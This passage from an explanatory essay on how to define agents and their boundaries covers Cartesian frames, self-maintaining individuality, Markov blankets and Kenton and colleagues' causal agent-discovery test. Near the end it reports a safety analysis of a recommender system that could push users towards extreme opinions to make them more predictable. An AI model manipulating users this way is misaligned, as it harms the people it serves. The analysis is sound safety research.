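What the agent can observe changes in the opposite direction. In this theory, an agent observes whether it is raining if it can make its choice depend on the rain. Formally, for any two of its options, it must have a third that matches the first in rain and the second in sun. The person with the umbrella has no such option, but would gain one by looking out of the window before deciding. The bystander has only one option, so it meets the definition trivially and observes everything. The person and the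 weather, treated as one agent, observe nothing that could have gone either way. Garrabrant proves that no agent can both control and observe the same property, provided the environment has at least one option.

The theory's main tool for comparing two frames is a morphism, which is a pair of translations. One translation, g, turns each option a of the first agent into an option of the second agent. The other, h, runs backwards and turns each option f of the second environment into an option of the first. Both routes must lead to the same world:

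a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f,

where the dot and the star look up worlds in the first and second tables. If a morphism exists, the second agent can ensure everything the first can, because every world in row g(a) already appears in row a. There are morphisms from the bystander to the person, and from the person to the person and weather together. There is none in either direction between the person and the weather treated as an agent, so the theory does not rank those two.

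Garrabrant and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which one agent can be part of another. The smaller agent can have fewer options in the same environment, as when a driver rules out the country road, or it can be a member of a team, with the other members' choices moved into the environment. They prove that every subagent can be obtained by first removing some of the larger agent's options and then moving some of its remaining choices into the environment. Only the first step can remove possible worlds from the table.

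Two frames can also be equivalent. The theory treats two options as the same if they lead to the same worlds whatever the other side does, so duplicate rows and columns make no difference. Suppose someone can choose whether to ask for chocolate, and the kitchen has either apples or oranges, with or without chocolate, which gives four columns. If the person likes both fruits equally and the worlds record only how much they enjoy the snack, two columns are enough, one for a kitchen with chocolate and one for a kitchen without it.

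In the slipping lever example, when the motor is outside the agent, choosing left pays 1 if the motor works and 0 if it slips, and choosing right does the reverse. The agent therefore cannot ensure a payment. With the motor inside the agent, it can. The tables would be exactly the same if the motor slipped only once in a million pulls, because the frames contain no probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability and utility for later work, and expect utility to be easier to add. The theory also assumes that whatever is on the agent's side can choose freely, so it can be used to compare the person with the weather but not to determine which of them is an agent.

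### What stays the same

Moving the boundary does not change the joint behaviour of the whole system. Whichever parts an observer calls the agent, the left lever moves 90% of the time, the two robots choose the same door as often as before, and the same four umbrella worlds remain possible. Anything calculated from that behaviour alone, such as the average payment, also stays the same, as do comparisons between two fully specified ways of behaving. In the lever example, always choosing left earns 0.8 more than always choosing right under all three boundaries.

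The meaning of "the best the agent could do" changes when the boundary moves, because the boundary determines which alternatives the agent had. An observer can often remove the ambiguity by naming the part that is allowed to vary. Wherever the boundary is drawn, replacing the motor with a reliable one would raise the average payment from 0.9 to 1, but rewriting the program, with the same motor and no advance warning of slips, would not raise it.

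## Can a system draw its own boundary?

Nothing in an Atari-playing program favours one boundary over another, so the observer has to pick one. Living things seem different. A bacterium, for example, makes the molecules of its own membrane and repairs the membrane whether or not anyone is observing it. If some systems make their own boundaries in this way, an observer can discover those boundaries rather than choose them, and the first of Abel and colleagues' four claims fails for those systems.

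Barandiaran and colleagues built their definition of agency on this idea. They agree that an observer can divide things into system and environment at will. Someone could call a table, a pen, a computer and a lamp a "workplace", for example, but they form a unit only because they are useful to the person who works there. Physical forces don't settle where the boundary lies either. Gravity holds planets near a star, but astronomers still decide by convention what belongs to a planetary system. They think people usually call a robot an agent for similarly weak reasons, because its parts are fixed together and it does something its designer finds useful.

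"Defining Agency" (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires a system to define its own individuality to count as an agent. It draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas's contrast between the identity that people give an artefact and the identity that an organism has of its own.

They also give a test for whether a set of processes forms an individual. Each process must depend on at least one other in the set, enable at least one other, and run down if cut off from the rest. In a simple cell, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules together. The reactions also need sugar from outside, but the supply of sugar doesn't depend on the cell, so it belongs to the environment. A thermostat fails the test because its metal strip would last just as long if removed from the device.

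An experimenter can find out which processes depend on which by stopping one and seeing what else stops, but the results may not identify a single boundary. A beaver maintains a dam, and the pond behind the dam protects the beaver. If each depends on the other strongly enough, the test puts the dam inside the individual. Barandiaran and colleagues leave this kind of case open, along with the status of tools. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as one process and how long to wait for a dependent process to stop, since a beaver can survive a night without a pond. The experimenter therefore has much less choice about where to draw the boundary of a bacterium than that of a beaver.

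*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), by contrast, treats agent and environment as two interacting systems that an observer specifies. The boundary is part of the experimental set-up, and the paper looks for agency in how each side perturbs the other. The two approaches can be combined. An observer could start with the hypothesis that the boundary surrounds only the beaver, test it by disturbing processes on both sides, and redraw the boundary if the dam turns out to belong inside.

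### The regress argument

Barandiaran and colleagues also argue that observers can't draw every boundary. If a system cannot define itself as an individual, another agent has to separate it from its environment. That agent needs a boundary too, and if a third agent has to draw it, the explanation never ends.

I think this proves less than it seems to.

One observer that drew its own boundary would be enough to end the regress, and it could then draw boundaries around any number of thermostats. The regress argument counts only against the claim that a system becomes an agent when someone draws its boundary. It doesn't affect the weaker claim that anyone who measures agency must fix a boundary first, because an observer can do that even if nobody has drawn a boundary around the observer.

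The original individuality condition causes more trouble for Abel and colleagues. Their first claim relies on a weaker version that requires only a boundary. Under the original condition, it doesn't matter how many boundaries an observer could draw. Abel and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold under any reasonable change in the definition, and they add that it doesn't rest on individuality alone. But Barandiaran and colleagues derive a system's norms from the same network of processes that makes it an individual. A cell, for example, ought to do whatever keeps that network going. Determining the boundary this way would therefore help determine the goal.

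The condition on the source of action better supports Abel and colleagues' position. A cell meets it by altering the conditions of its exchange with its surroundings, such as how easily molecules pass through its membrane. But if a modeller treats the membrane's permeability as another variable in the equations, the cell and its surroundings simply affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this is often the modeller's choice and want a principled way to make it. So even a system that makes its own boundary can meet or fail one of their conditions depending on how someone models it.

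### Markov blankets

Abel and colleagues mention the Markov blanket, a statistical way to draw a boundary. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables that, once known, make everything else in the model irrelevant to predicting that variable. In a causal graph, the blanket contains the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced Markov blankets in 1988. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in a house. Movement or a power surge can set off the alarm, and two neighbours phone the owner if they hear it. The Markov blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge.

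The surge is included because it affects what the owner can infer from the alarm, even though it neither causes movement nor results from it. If movement and surges each occur on one night in ten, independently, and either always sets off the alarm, then the alarm sounds on 19 nights in 100. There is movement on 10 of those 19 nights, so hearing the alarm raises the probability of movement from 10% to about 53%. That probability falls back to 10% if the owner learns that there was a surge, and rises to 100% if the owner learns that there wasn't. Once the owner knows whether the alarm sounded, a phone call provides no further information about movement.

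The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used Markov blankets to mark the boundaries of organisms. In their free energy principle, a mathematical framework for how living systems persist, an organism's blanket consists of the sensory and active states through which its inside and outside affect each other.

Bruineberg and colleagues object that finding a blanket in a model doesn't make it a boundary in the world. The burglar, cat, alarm and power surge in the alarm example don't form the edge of anything. If the modeller adds a motion sensor between the movement and the alarm, the surge drops out of the blanket, even though the house hasn't changed. They distinguish a scientist who uses blankets to reason about an organism from an organism that makes inferences from behind a blanket. Only the second idea could show where an agent ends, and it needs philosophical premises that the mathematics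 doesn't supply.

In a reply published alongside the article, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) find the distinction between blankets as tools and blankets as real boundaries too sharp and prefer a continuum. Another reply argues that a general theory of agents shouldn't be expected to yield a single boundary, and that the extra assumptions needed to pick one need not be arbitrary. This view is close to frame-dependence, but it allows for reasons to prefer some frames.

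Other commentators criticized blankets more harshly. Some argued that the required independence holds only in special cases, because organisms and their surroundings affect each other so pervasively. For instance, a cell that absorbed sugar an hour ago may still contain some of it, so its contents carry information about its past surroundings that the present state of its membrane does not. Another objection was that the free energy framework assumes that a blanket exists and doesn't describe how an organism makes one.

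Movement causes a further difficulty, raised in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, a discussion on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum. If a model has one variable for each place at each time, a swimming bacterium occupies different variables depending on where it goes. No fixed set of variables can then serve as its blanket, so the modeller has to locate the bacterium before drawing one.

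Even a perfect Markov blanket would not show that the system made it. For example, the wall of a sealed tin separates soup from the kitchen quite well, even though the soup did not make the wall.

### A boundary between levels

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi repeat the regress argument about boundaries, but then take the division between system and environment as given and ask how an action can begin inside a system. They see a regress here too: muscles move because motor neurons fire, those neurons fire because of activity in the motor cortex, and so on, with no obvious place to stop.

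Ohmura and colleagues propose a system with two levels that follow different laws. The higher level sets equations, and the lower level adjusts itself until they hold. In a toy version, one part of a network multiplies a number by x and another part adds y. The higher level requires that the order of the two operations make no difference. If x = 3 and y = 2, an input d becomes 3d + 6 when the addition comes first and 3d + 2 when the multiplication comes first, an error of 4. The lower level could remove the error by lowering x to 1. If the higher level then requires that adding y twice give the same result as adding it once, the lower level has to adjust again, bringing y to 0. Ohmura and colleagues equate the "I" that initiates actions with the law that changes the equations.

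This puts the important boundary between two levels of the system. The agent's body belongs to the lower level, along with the environment, and several agents can share that level. But the higher level's independence seems to depend on the choice of variables. In a real machine, something physical has to store the current equation, such as a few cells of computer memory, and the model leaves that storage out of the lower level. If a modeller includes it, a single set of laws describes the whole machine, and the higher level no longer has an influence of its own. Ohmura and colleagues consider such implementation details inessential to agency, but their boundary depends on leaving them out. They also say it isn't yet clear how the system would acquire "meaningful" goals.

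### The system's summary and the observer's

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, apply the contrast between system and observer to coarse-graining, which means describing something with fewer or broader variables. An observer might summarise billions of molecules as "a bacterium swimming towards sugar". Horibe and Suzuki argue that the bacterium also summarises its own molecular states, in the sense that many different states produce the same chemical signal, which then controls its movement. This coarse-graining would exist without an observer.

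They require a loop in which a system compresses its detailed states and the compressed variables go on to constrain those states. They also require a gap between the system's own dynamics and the observer's model of it, and the gap must come from the system's own organisation. They apply these conditions to a range of cases, including the following:

| System | Compresses its states? | Do broad variables constrain it? | Self-generated gap? | Agent? |
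| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rolling stone | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Watt governor, which regulates an engine's speed mechanically | No | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimally |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maximally |

Language models fail only the gap condition, because training adjusts them to fit an objective that people chose. Their layers compress text, and their internal states constrain what they produce next.

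The gap is hard to measure, however. Horibe and Suzuki suggest changing a system's environment and checking whether it reorganises in ways that no fixed model captures. A more flexible model might capture the reorganisation. They accept that an observer could in theory describe the system's dynamics completely, but say the origin of those dynamics would still matter. If so, two physically identical networks could be classified differently because of their histories, and no test of their present behaviour would reveal the difference.

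One of their main examples also concerns a population rather than an individual. *E. coli* bacteria turn down their respiration genes when the temperature rises, because warmth usually precedes a loss of oxygen. When experimenters reversed this correlation, the population evolved a weaker response over generations, so the example doesn't show an individual bacterium reorganising itself. Horibe and Suzuki acknowledge that their proposed measures are still external evaluations. The coarse-graining they describe may belong to the system, but an observer still has to identify it.

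### What a boundary leaves open

A boundary that a system draws for itself would at most identify the candidate agent. A cell undergoing passive osmosis, a person with a tremor and a kitten being warmed by its mother all have such a boundary, but none of them is acting in those cases. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define agency for a particular interaction, so the same person can be an agent in walking across a room but not in trembling.

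The boundary does give some evidence about goals. Bacteria swim towards certain sugars and amino acids but, as Horibe and Suzuki note, swim away from the same substances at concentrations that threaten their internal balance. Self-maintenance predicts this reversal, unlike the simpler goal of getting as much of these substances as possible.

Self-maintenance doesn't always determine a single goal, though. Barandiaran and colleagues count networks of habits as self-sustaining, along with networks of chemical reactions. Smoking can maintain a habit while it damages the body, so it can satisfy one norm and violate another. Their definition of adaptation doesn't resolve the conflict, because it requires only that an action help maintain some of the system's processes. An observer who asks whether the smoker is acting adaptively still has to specify which network they mean.

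### Do AI systems have one?

People assign the boundaries of most present AI systems. A language model's weights stay on a disk whether or not the model answers well, and engineers decide which weights, instructions and tools make up one "agent". *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity layer for robots that keep learning and can move from one body to another. This layer may help people keep track of which robot is which, but in Jonas's terms it accords the robot an identity. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency also excludes systems that merely optimise a function fixed from outside, which rules out most trained models.

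The definition doesn't require an agent to be alive, so it doesn't rule out AI in principle. It might already apply to something larger than an AI model, such as the company that runs it. The model earns revenue, which pays for the staff and servers that keep the model running. If these processes depend on one another in the right way, the individual is the company, and the model is one of its parts. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk similarly argues that this approach to agency can cover groups and combinations of humans and machines.

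*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an attempt to give a single program its own individuality, secured by cryptography on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The paper covers normativity only as an economic precondition, which is weaker than having interests. The program would also depend on the people who run those computers, but that alone doesn't disqualify it, since a cell depends on sugar it doesn't make. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' test, the program's own activity must sustain the processes that keep it running, and the program must break down if that activity stops.

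## How does the causal test decide whether something is an agent?

Kenton and colleagues require only that an agent would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. It doesn't have to maintain itself or make its own boundary. The idea comes from Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons. Someone who acts to get a result should stop on learning that the action no longer produces it.

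One of their examples is a firm that sets a price to maximise profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit costs 4 to make and customers buy 120 − 10P units at price P. The profit, (P − 4)(120 − 10P), is highest at a price of 8, where the firm sells 40 units and earns 160. If customers become more sensitive to price and buy only 120 − 15P units, the firm sells nothing at a price of 8. Once it knows about the change, it cuts the price to 6, sells 30 units and earns 60.

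The rock that happens to block a pipe would not have adapted to a wider one. But an observer who saw only the original price and the original rock would think both perfectly suited to a purpose. Kenton and colleagues raise this problem for an earlier formal definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of a goal. That definition depends only on what a system actually does, so the rock may qualify as an agent. It also works poorly for very simple choices, because a single choice between left and right is too short to compress.

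### Rules as variables

To test the firm, an experimenter has to change how sales depend on the price. Setting the price or sales directly would not do this. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair every ordinary variable in a causal graph with a mechanism variable, which represents the rule for how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism variable for sales has values such as "120 − 10P" and "120 − 15P", and the one for the price is the firm's pricing policy.

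Arrows can also run from one mechanism variable to another, although causal modellers commonly assume that changing one rule leaves all the others alone. For example, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in Switzerland and the Netherlands, even though the two countries have very different altitudes. Agents violate this assumption, since the firm changes its pricing rule when customers change their buying rule. This arrow runs from the buying rule to the pricing rule, the reverse of the ordinary arrow from price to sales. If two firms compete, each one's pricing rule can depend on the other's, so Kenton and colleagues allow loops among mechanism variables, though not among ordinary ones.

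This formalism is adapted from work that combines causal models with game theory. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced "mechanised games", in which an intervention can come either before or after the players choose their policies. Agents can adapt their policies to an intervention on a mechanism variable, which comes before that choice, but not to an intervention on an ordinary variable, which comes after it. For example, if a flood keeps customers at home one afternoon, sales fall whatever the price is, and a firm that set its price that morning cannot respond. But if customers permanently change their habits, the firm can change its policy.

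### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability 0.75 it reaches the square it chose, and otherwise it slides into the opposite one. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise.

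The graph has three ordinary variables. The mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. The three mechanism variables are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the floor and the placement of the cheese.

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. The following table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the floor or the placement of the cheese.

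| Chance that a move succeeds | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Value of going right | Value of going left | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

A mouse that knows about the changes and wants the cheese will switch to going left in the second and third rows. The graph therefore has arrows from the cheese's placement and the floor's slipperiness to the mouse's policy.

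The last row shows how an experimenter could miss this. If p is the chance that a move succeeds and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right, going right is better than going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The best choice changes only if one of the two probabilities crosses one half and the other doesn't, so moving q from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't change it. A single change of policy is enough to justify an arrow, but if the policy stays the same, the experimenter can conclude little until they have tried interventions that should change the best choice.

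The two arrows don't yet distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. To tell these apart, the experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese, for example by making the cheese equally likely to be on either side. The mouse then gets the cheese half the time wherever it ends up, so it has no reason to care how slippery the floor is and stops adapting to changes in the ice. This shows that the mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

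Kenton and colleagues call this kind of cut a structural mechanism intervention. It gives a variable a new rule under which the variable no longer depends on its ordinary causes. If m is the new rule for a variable V, then

P(V | causes of V, do(m)) = P(V | do(m)).

Giving the mouse cheese on every run, wherever it goes, would also be a structural intervention. To cut the link between where the mouse goes and whether it gets cheese, the experimenter has to change a rule rather than fix the outcome of a single run, so that the mouse can find out about the change.

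### From experiments to agents

The general version of this test looks for what Kenton and colleagues call terminal edges. An arrow from the rule for W to the rule for V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- The rule for V still responds to the rule for W after the experimenter cuts W off from the variables it directly affects.
- The rule for V stops responding to the rule for W when the experimenter cuts V off from the variables it directly affects.

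The arrow from the placement of the cheese to the mouse's policy meets both conditions. Getting the cheese doesn't affect anything else in the graph, so it has no outgoing arrows to cut. To stop the mouse's choice from affecting its position, the experimenter can make the floor so slick that the mouse is equally likely to land on either side, whatever it tries to do. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the placement of the cheese. The arrow from the slipperiness of the floor fails the first condition, as the previous experiment showed.

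The second condition excludes systems that respond to a change for reasons other than its consequences. Suppose a lamp always hangs over the square where the cheese is more likely to be, and the mouse simply runs away from light. Moving the cheese, and the lamp with it, changes which way the mouse runs. But the mouse would run from the lamp even if the floor were so slick that running didn't affect where it ended up, so the arrow isn't terminal.

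Algorithm 1 finds all these arrows by experiment. For every ordered pair of variables, including mechanism variables, the experimenter holds all other variables fixed, changes the first and checks whether the probabilities of the second change. If they do under any setting of the other variables, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. The experimenter then checks each arrow between mechanism variables against the two conditions.

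Algorithm 2 needs no more experiments. If a terminal edge runs from the rule for W to the rule for V, then V is a decision and W is a utility. Every other variable is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. In the example, the mouse's choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and position is a chance variable. The experimenter did not have to assume that the mouse was making a decision or wanted cheese. However, someone did have to choose the variables, and a different choice can change the result.

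The number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables because the procedure, as written, tests every ordered pair of variables and goes through the possible settings of all the others. The mouse's graph has six variables and so 30 ordered pairs. With 20 two-valued variables there are 380 pairs, and ruling out an arrow for one pair can take 2¹⁸ settings, or about 262,000. Zachary Kenton, who announced the paper with colleagues on the Alignment Forum, guessed in a discussion there that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables, but that accounts only for the number of pairs. Faster procedures exist for causal discovery, but they generally need extra assumptions.

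### What the guarantee depends on

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms work under certain conditions. Their Theorem 1 concerns a system that really does consist of agents with decisions and utilities. If it satisfies five assumptions, the algorithms recover the correct graph, including which decisions and utilities belong to which agent. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Its decisions and utilities form a single group, connected by the effects of the decisions on the utilities, and no such connection links it to another agent's group.
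2. After any intervention on the mechanism variables, every agent does what is best for it in every situation, given what the other agents do.
3. An agent that is indifferent between several policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
4. Only decisions have rules with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule.

The third is fairly harmless. It stops a mouse that switches arbitrarily between two equally good options from seeming to respond to something. Kenton and colleagues single out the first for excluding cases they would like to cover, and describe the others as more benign.

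For anyone testing a real system, though, the second looks by far the most demanding, because it requires agents to find out about every intervention and respond optimally. Suppose the mouse is used to going right, and the experimenter secretly lowers the chance of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.1. The mouse now finds cheese on 30% of its runs instead of 70%. It may work out the change after a few dozen runs, but an experimenter who checks on the next run will see it still going right, and a mouse that never works it out will look just like the rock. Informing a person is much easier, because the experimenter can tell them about the change.

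The research group has acknowledged that this is idealised. In an online follow-up, *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues write that the criteria are exact when agents are "ideal game-theoretic players". *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) relaxes the assumption that agents know about every change by letting each agent decide based only on the interventions it can see. This makes the models more realistic, but an experimenter who sees no response still can't tell whether the mouse is uninterested or doesn't know about the change.

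Algorithm 2 will still find a decision under weaker conditions, but it may also label some non-decisions as decisions. The model must include the utility, or a variable through which the decision affects it, and the agent must care enough about that variable for it to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also have interventions that change the agent's best policy, and must carry them out in a way that the agent can respond to.

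The fifth assumption is easy to satisfy in a simulation, where a programmer can rewrite any rule. To satisfy it for the firm, an experimenter would have to be able to make customers buy more as the price rose, or ignore the price.

The fourth assumption, that nothing other than a decision has the distinguishing mark, limits what the theorem shows. The proof relies on it to establish that the algorithms never mistake anything else for a decision. The theorem also starts from a system that already has decisions and utilities, so it shows that the algorithms recover those labels correctly, but not that whatever passes the test is an agent by some independent standard. In 2022 Kenton and colleagues described their method as discovering agents from empirical data. The abstract of the journal version, which appears in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024),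 adds the words "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

### Thermostats and frozen policies

The causal test is whether a system changes its policy, not just its actions. Suppose the mouse can smell where the cheese is on each run and always heads towards the smell. If the experimenter moves the cheese, the mouse runs the other way, but it is following the same rule, which still succeeds 75% of the time. A better test is to change the ice so that moves succeed only 25% of the time. A mouse that learns will start running away from the smell and go back to finding the cheese on 75% of its runs, while a mouse with a fixed reflex will keep running towards the smell and find it on 25%.

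Kenton and colleagues don't count an installed thermostat as an agent because it is like the mouse with the fixed reflex. But if its designers had known it would control a cooler instead of a heater, they would have made it turn the device on when the room got hot. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

The same goes for a policy learned by reinforcement learning. Suppose a program trains in the mouse's world and learns to go right. If training ends and the cheese then moves to the left, the program will keep going right and succeed 30% of the time. If it trains again in the changed world, it will learn to go left and succeed 70% of the time. This is why Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but, in general, not the frozen policy. The qualification is needed because some frozen policies can still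 adapt. For example, a language model with fixed weights can change its behaviour when a user describes a new situation in the prompt.

In these cases, whether the experimenter finds an agent depends on when the intervention happens. Changing the heater leads to a different thermostat only if the change comes before anyone designs the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues admit that considering a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they think it matters because it shows that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

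Under the causal test, an object's history matters as much as its behaviour. If a plumber cuts a rock to fit a pipe, and an identical rock rolls into another pipe by accident, only the first rock counts as an agent, together with the process that made it, because the plumber would have cut a wider rock for a wider pipe. A chair together with its carpenter would count for the same reason. It seems more natural to call the plumber and the carpenter agents, and the rock and the chair things they made for a purpose. In a critique of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, and would find it strange to call a system together with the process that created it an agent. He suggested calling whatever passes the test a "consequentialist" instead.

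One could also treat adaptation as a matter of degree. The follow-up by MacDermott and colleagues proposes measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, using interventions on different timescales. A person who feels cold puts on a coat within minutes, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. Such a measure could rank the person above the species without our deciding which of them is really an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also builds a graded notion on the causal definition, ranking systems by how they generate actions, model outcomes and adapt.

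### Where do the mechanism variables come from?

Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, raised a more basic problem in the Alignment Forum discussion. He wrote that the definition works well on a graph already divided into ordinary variables and mechanism variables. But a physical system doesn't come divided this way. To apply the test, someone has to decide what counts as a policy, and whether anything inside the system represents the effects of its actions. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant that joins a fight does so because it represents a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition was more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them.

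Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, replied that reflexes are like thermostats. Humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so reflexes come from an "agentic decision by evolution", as does the ant's behaviour. He added that he would like to define "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and don't just inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. A human would probably qualify, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, and an ant probably would not. That distinction would also separate the carpenter from the chair, but Everitt called his thoughts on it half-developed.

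On the division of variables, Everitt agreed that the formalism depends on it, but said that Kenton and colleagues should have drawn more attention to an appendix that shows how to derive it when a situation repeats. The appendix uses a program that repeatedly pulls one of several levers and receives a reward. The derivation starts with two rounds:

1. Draw the lever and the reward for each round, along with the rules that govern them. The program's policy in round two depends on which lever it pulled in round one and what it received.
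2. Remove the lever and the reward of round one from the graph. The rule for rewards used to affect the later policy by way of the first reward, so it now has a direct arrow to that policy.
3. Merge the two rules for rewards into one variable, and merge the two policies into another. Setting a merged variable means setting it in both rounds, and observing it means observing round two.

In the resulting graph, the lever affects the reward, and the rule for rewards affects the policy. Algorithm 2 then correctly labels the lever as a decision and the reward as a utility. The derivation also helps explain the arrow from the rule for rewards to the policy. The rule influences the policy only through past rewards, which the program learns from.

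This answer works well for a mouse that runs the same course every day, but less well for a choice that someone makes only once, such as whether to emigrate. Even when events repeat, someone has to decide which ones count as rounds of the same game. For a spinal reflex, the rounds would have to be generations, and the learner would be a lineage rather than a person.

Everitt and Matt MacDermott, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, later accepted a version of the objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024). That paper points out that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism, and that a modeller can write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables. Its example is another mouse, which sees whether the cheese is to its left or right, moves, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. The algorithm finds an agent if the modeller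 labels the right variables as mechanisms, but finds none if the modeller draws the same three variables as an ordinary causal graph. The paper proposes a measure of goal-directedness that needs no such labels.

Leventov adds that a mechanism can be "purely a product of the modeller's imagination" if nobody can intervene on it and the only evidence for it is the variable it governs. In the mouse example, he would place the mechanism variables in the mouse's brain, as beliefs it forms by observing what happens. He has a point, because the mouse's policy stays the same if an experimenter moves the cheese without the mouse noticing, but changes if the experimenter misleads the mouse and leaves the cheese where it is. The policy therefore depends directly on the mouse's beliefs, and the cheese's location matters only if it affects them. Kenton and colleagues leave out this intermediate step by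 assuming that agents learn about every change. But they also advise modellers to include a mechanism variable only if it is clear how to measure and set it, which rules out purely imaginary ones.

Leventov also objects to the idea that policies stay fixed within a single round. A person can abandon a policy because of one event, such as a betrayal, and other people may plan for that possibility. A graph that allows policies to respond only to earlier rounds leaves this out.

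The division between ordinary and mechanism variables can affect conclusions about safety. An earlier paper that Everitt co-wrote considered programs that recommend content, which might push users towards extreme opinions because extreme users are easier to predict. It proposed rewarding the program for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, instead of for actual clicks. In the ordinary causal graph, the program then has no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues find a gap in this argument by adding the mechanism variables. If engineers trained the user model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model's predictions and therefore the program's policy. The program adapts to how its recommendations influence people, so by Kenton and colleagues' test it influences them in a goal-directed way. If the engineers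 built the user model another way, the original argument may still hold, but the ordinary graph looks the same in both cases. Leventov thinks the original graph is confused, because it shows the user model as an ordinary variable when it is a mechanism variable.

Everitt regards this kind of clarification as the main purpose of the work. When a reader asked how much computation the method would need, he replied that it was "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms exist. When reminded in another comment that the paper repeatedly mentions experiments and empirical data, he said he had put it too strongly. He wrote that the experiment only has to be possible in principle, because that possibility grounds the concept even if nobody ever runs it. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about computation, but it doesn't answer Carey, because even an experimenter with unlimited time and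 money would have to decide which variables are rules before running the first experiment.

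## When does the causal test find one agent, several or none?

Before an experimenter can decide which variables are rules, someone has to decide which variables to include at all. Kenton and colleagues show how much depends on this with the example of a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not. Three modellers who choose different variables get different labels from Algorithm 2:

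| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three answers are reasonable. The designer chose a blueprint both to get correct readings and to get a certain kind of thermometer. In general, if a model leaves out the real utility, the algorithm labels that utility's direct causes as utilities. If a model leaves out a decision, the algorithm labels the decision's direct effects as decisions.

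The first two modellers don't contradict each other, because "the rule for the thermometer" means different things in their models. If the model includes the blueprint, the rule is how the workshop turns blueprints into thermometers, which stays the same when people switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Without the blueprint, the rule is what kind of thermometer comes out, which changes with the scale because the designer draws a different blueprint.

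The mouse on the icy floor can be relabelled in the same way. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model, the mouse's position becomes its utility, so the mouse seems to want to be on the right. This model predicts how the mouse will react to a more slippery floor, but not that it will run left when the cheese moves. If the experimenter leaves out the mouse's choice instead, the mouse's position becomes the decision. The mouse then seems to pick the better square only 75% of the time, because its slips count as choices.

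The test can also find no agent. This is correct for a chain of causes in which no rule responds to any other, but it can also happen because the model leaves too much out. A model that contains only the thermometer has no agent, because a terminal edge needs two variables. An experimenter who records only whether the mouse has left the middle square will never see it adapt, because it always leaves. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a gardener called Mr Jones, whose sprinkler breaks, has no agency relative to a model of the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around his garden.

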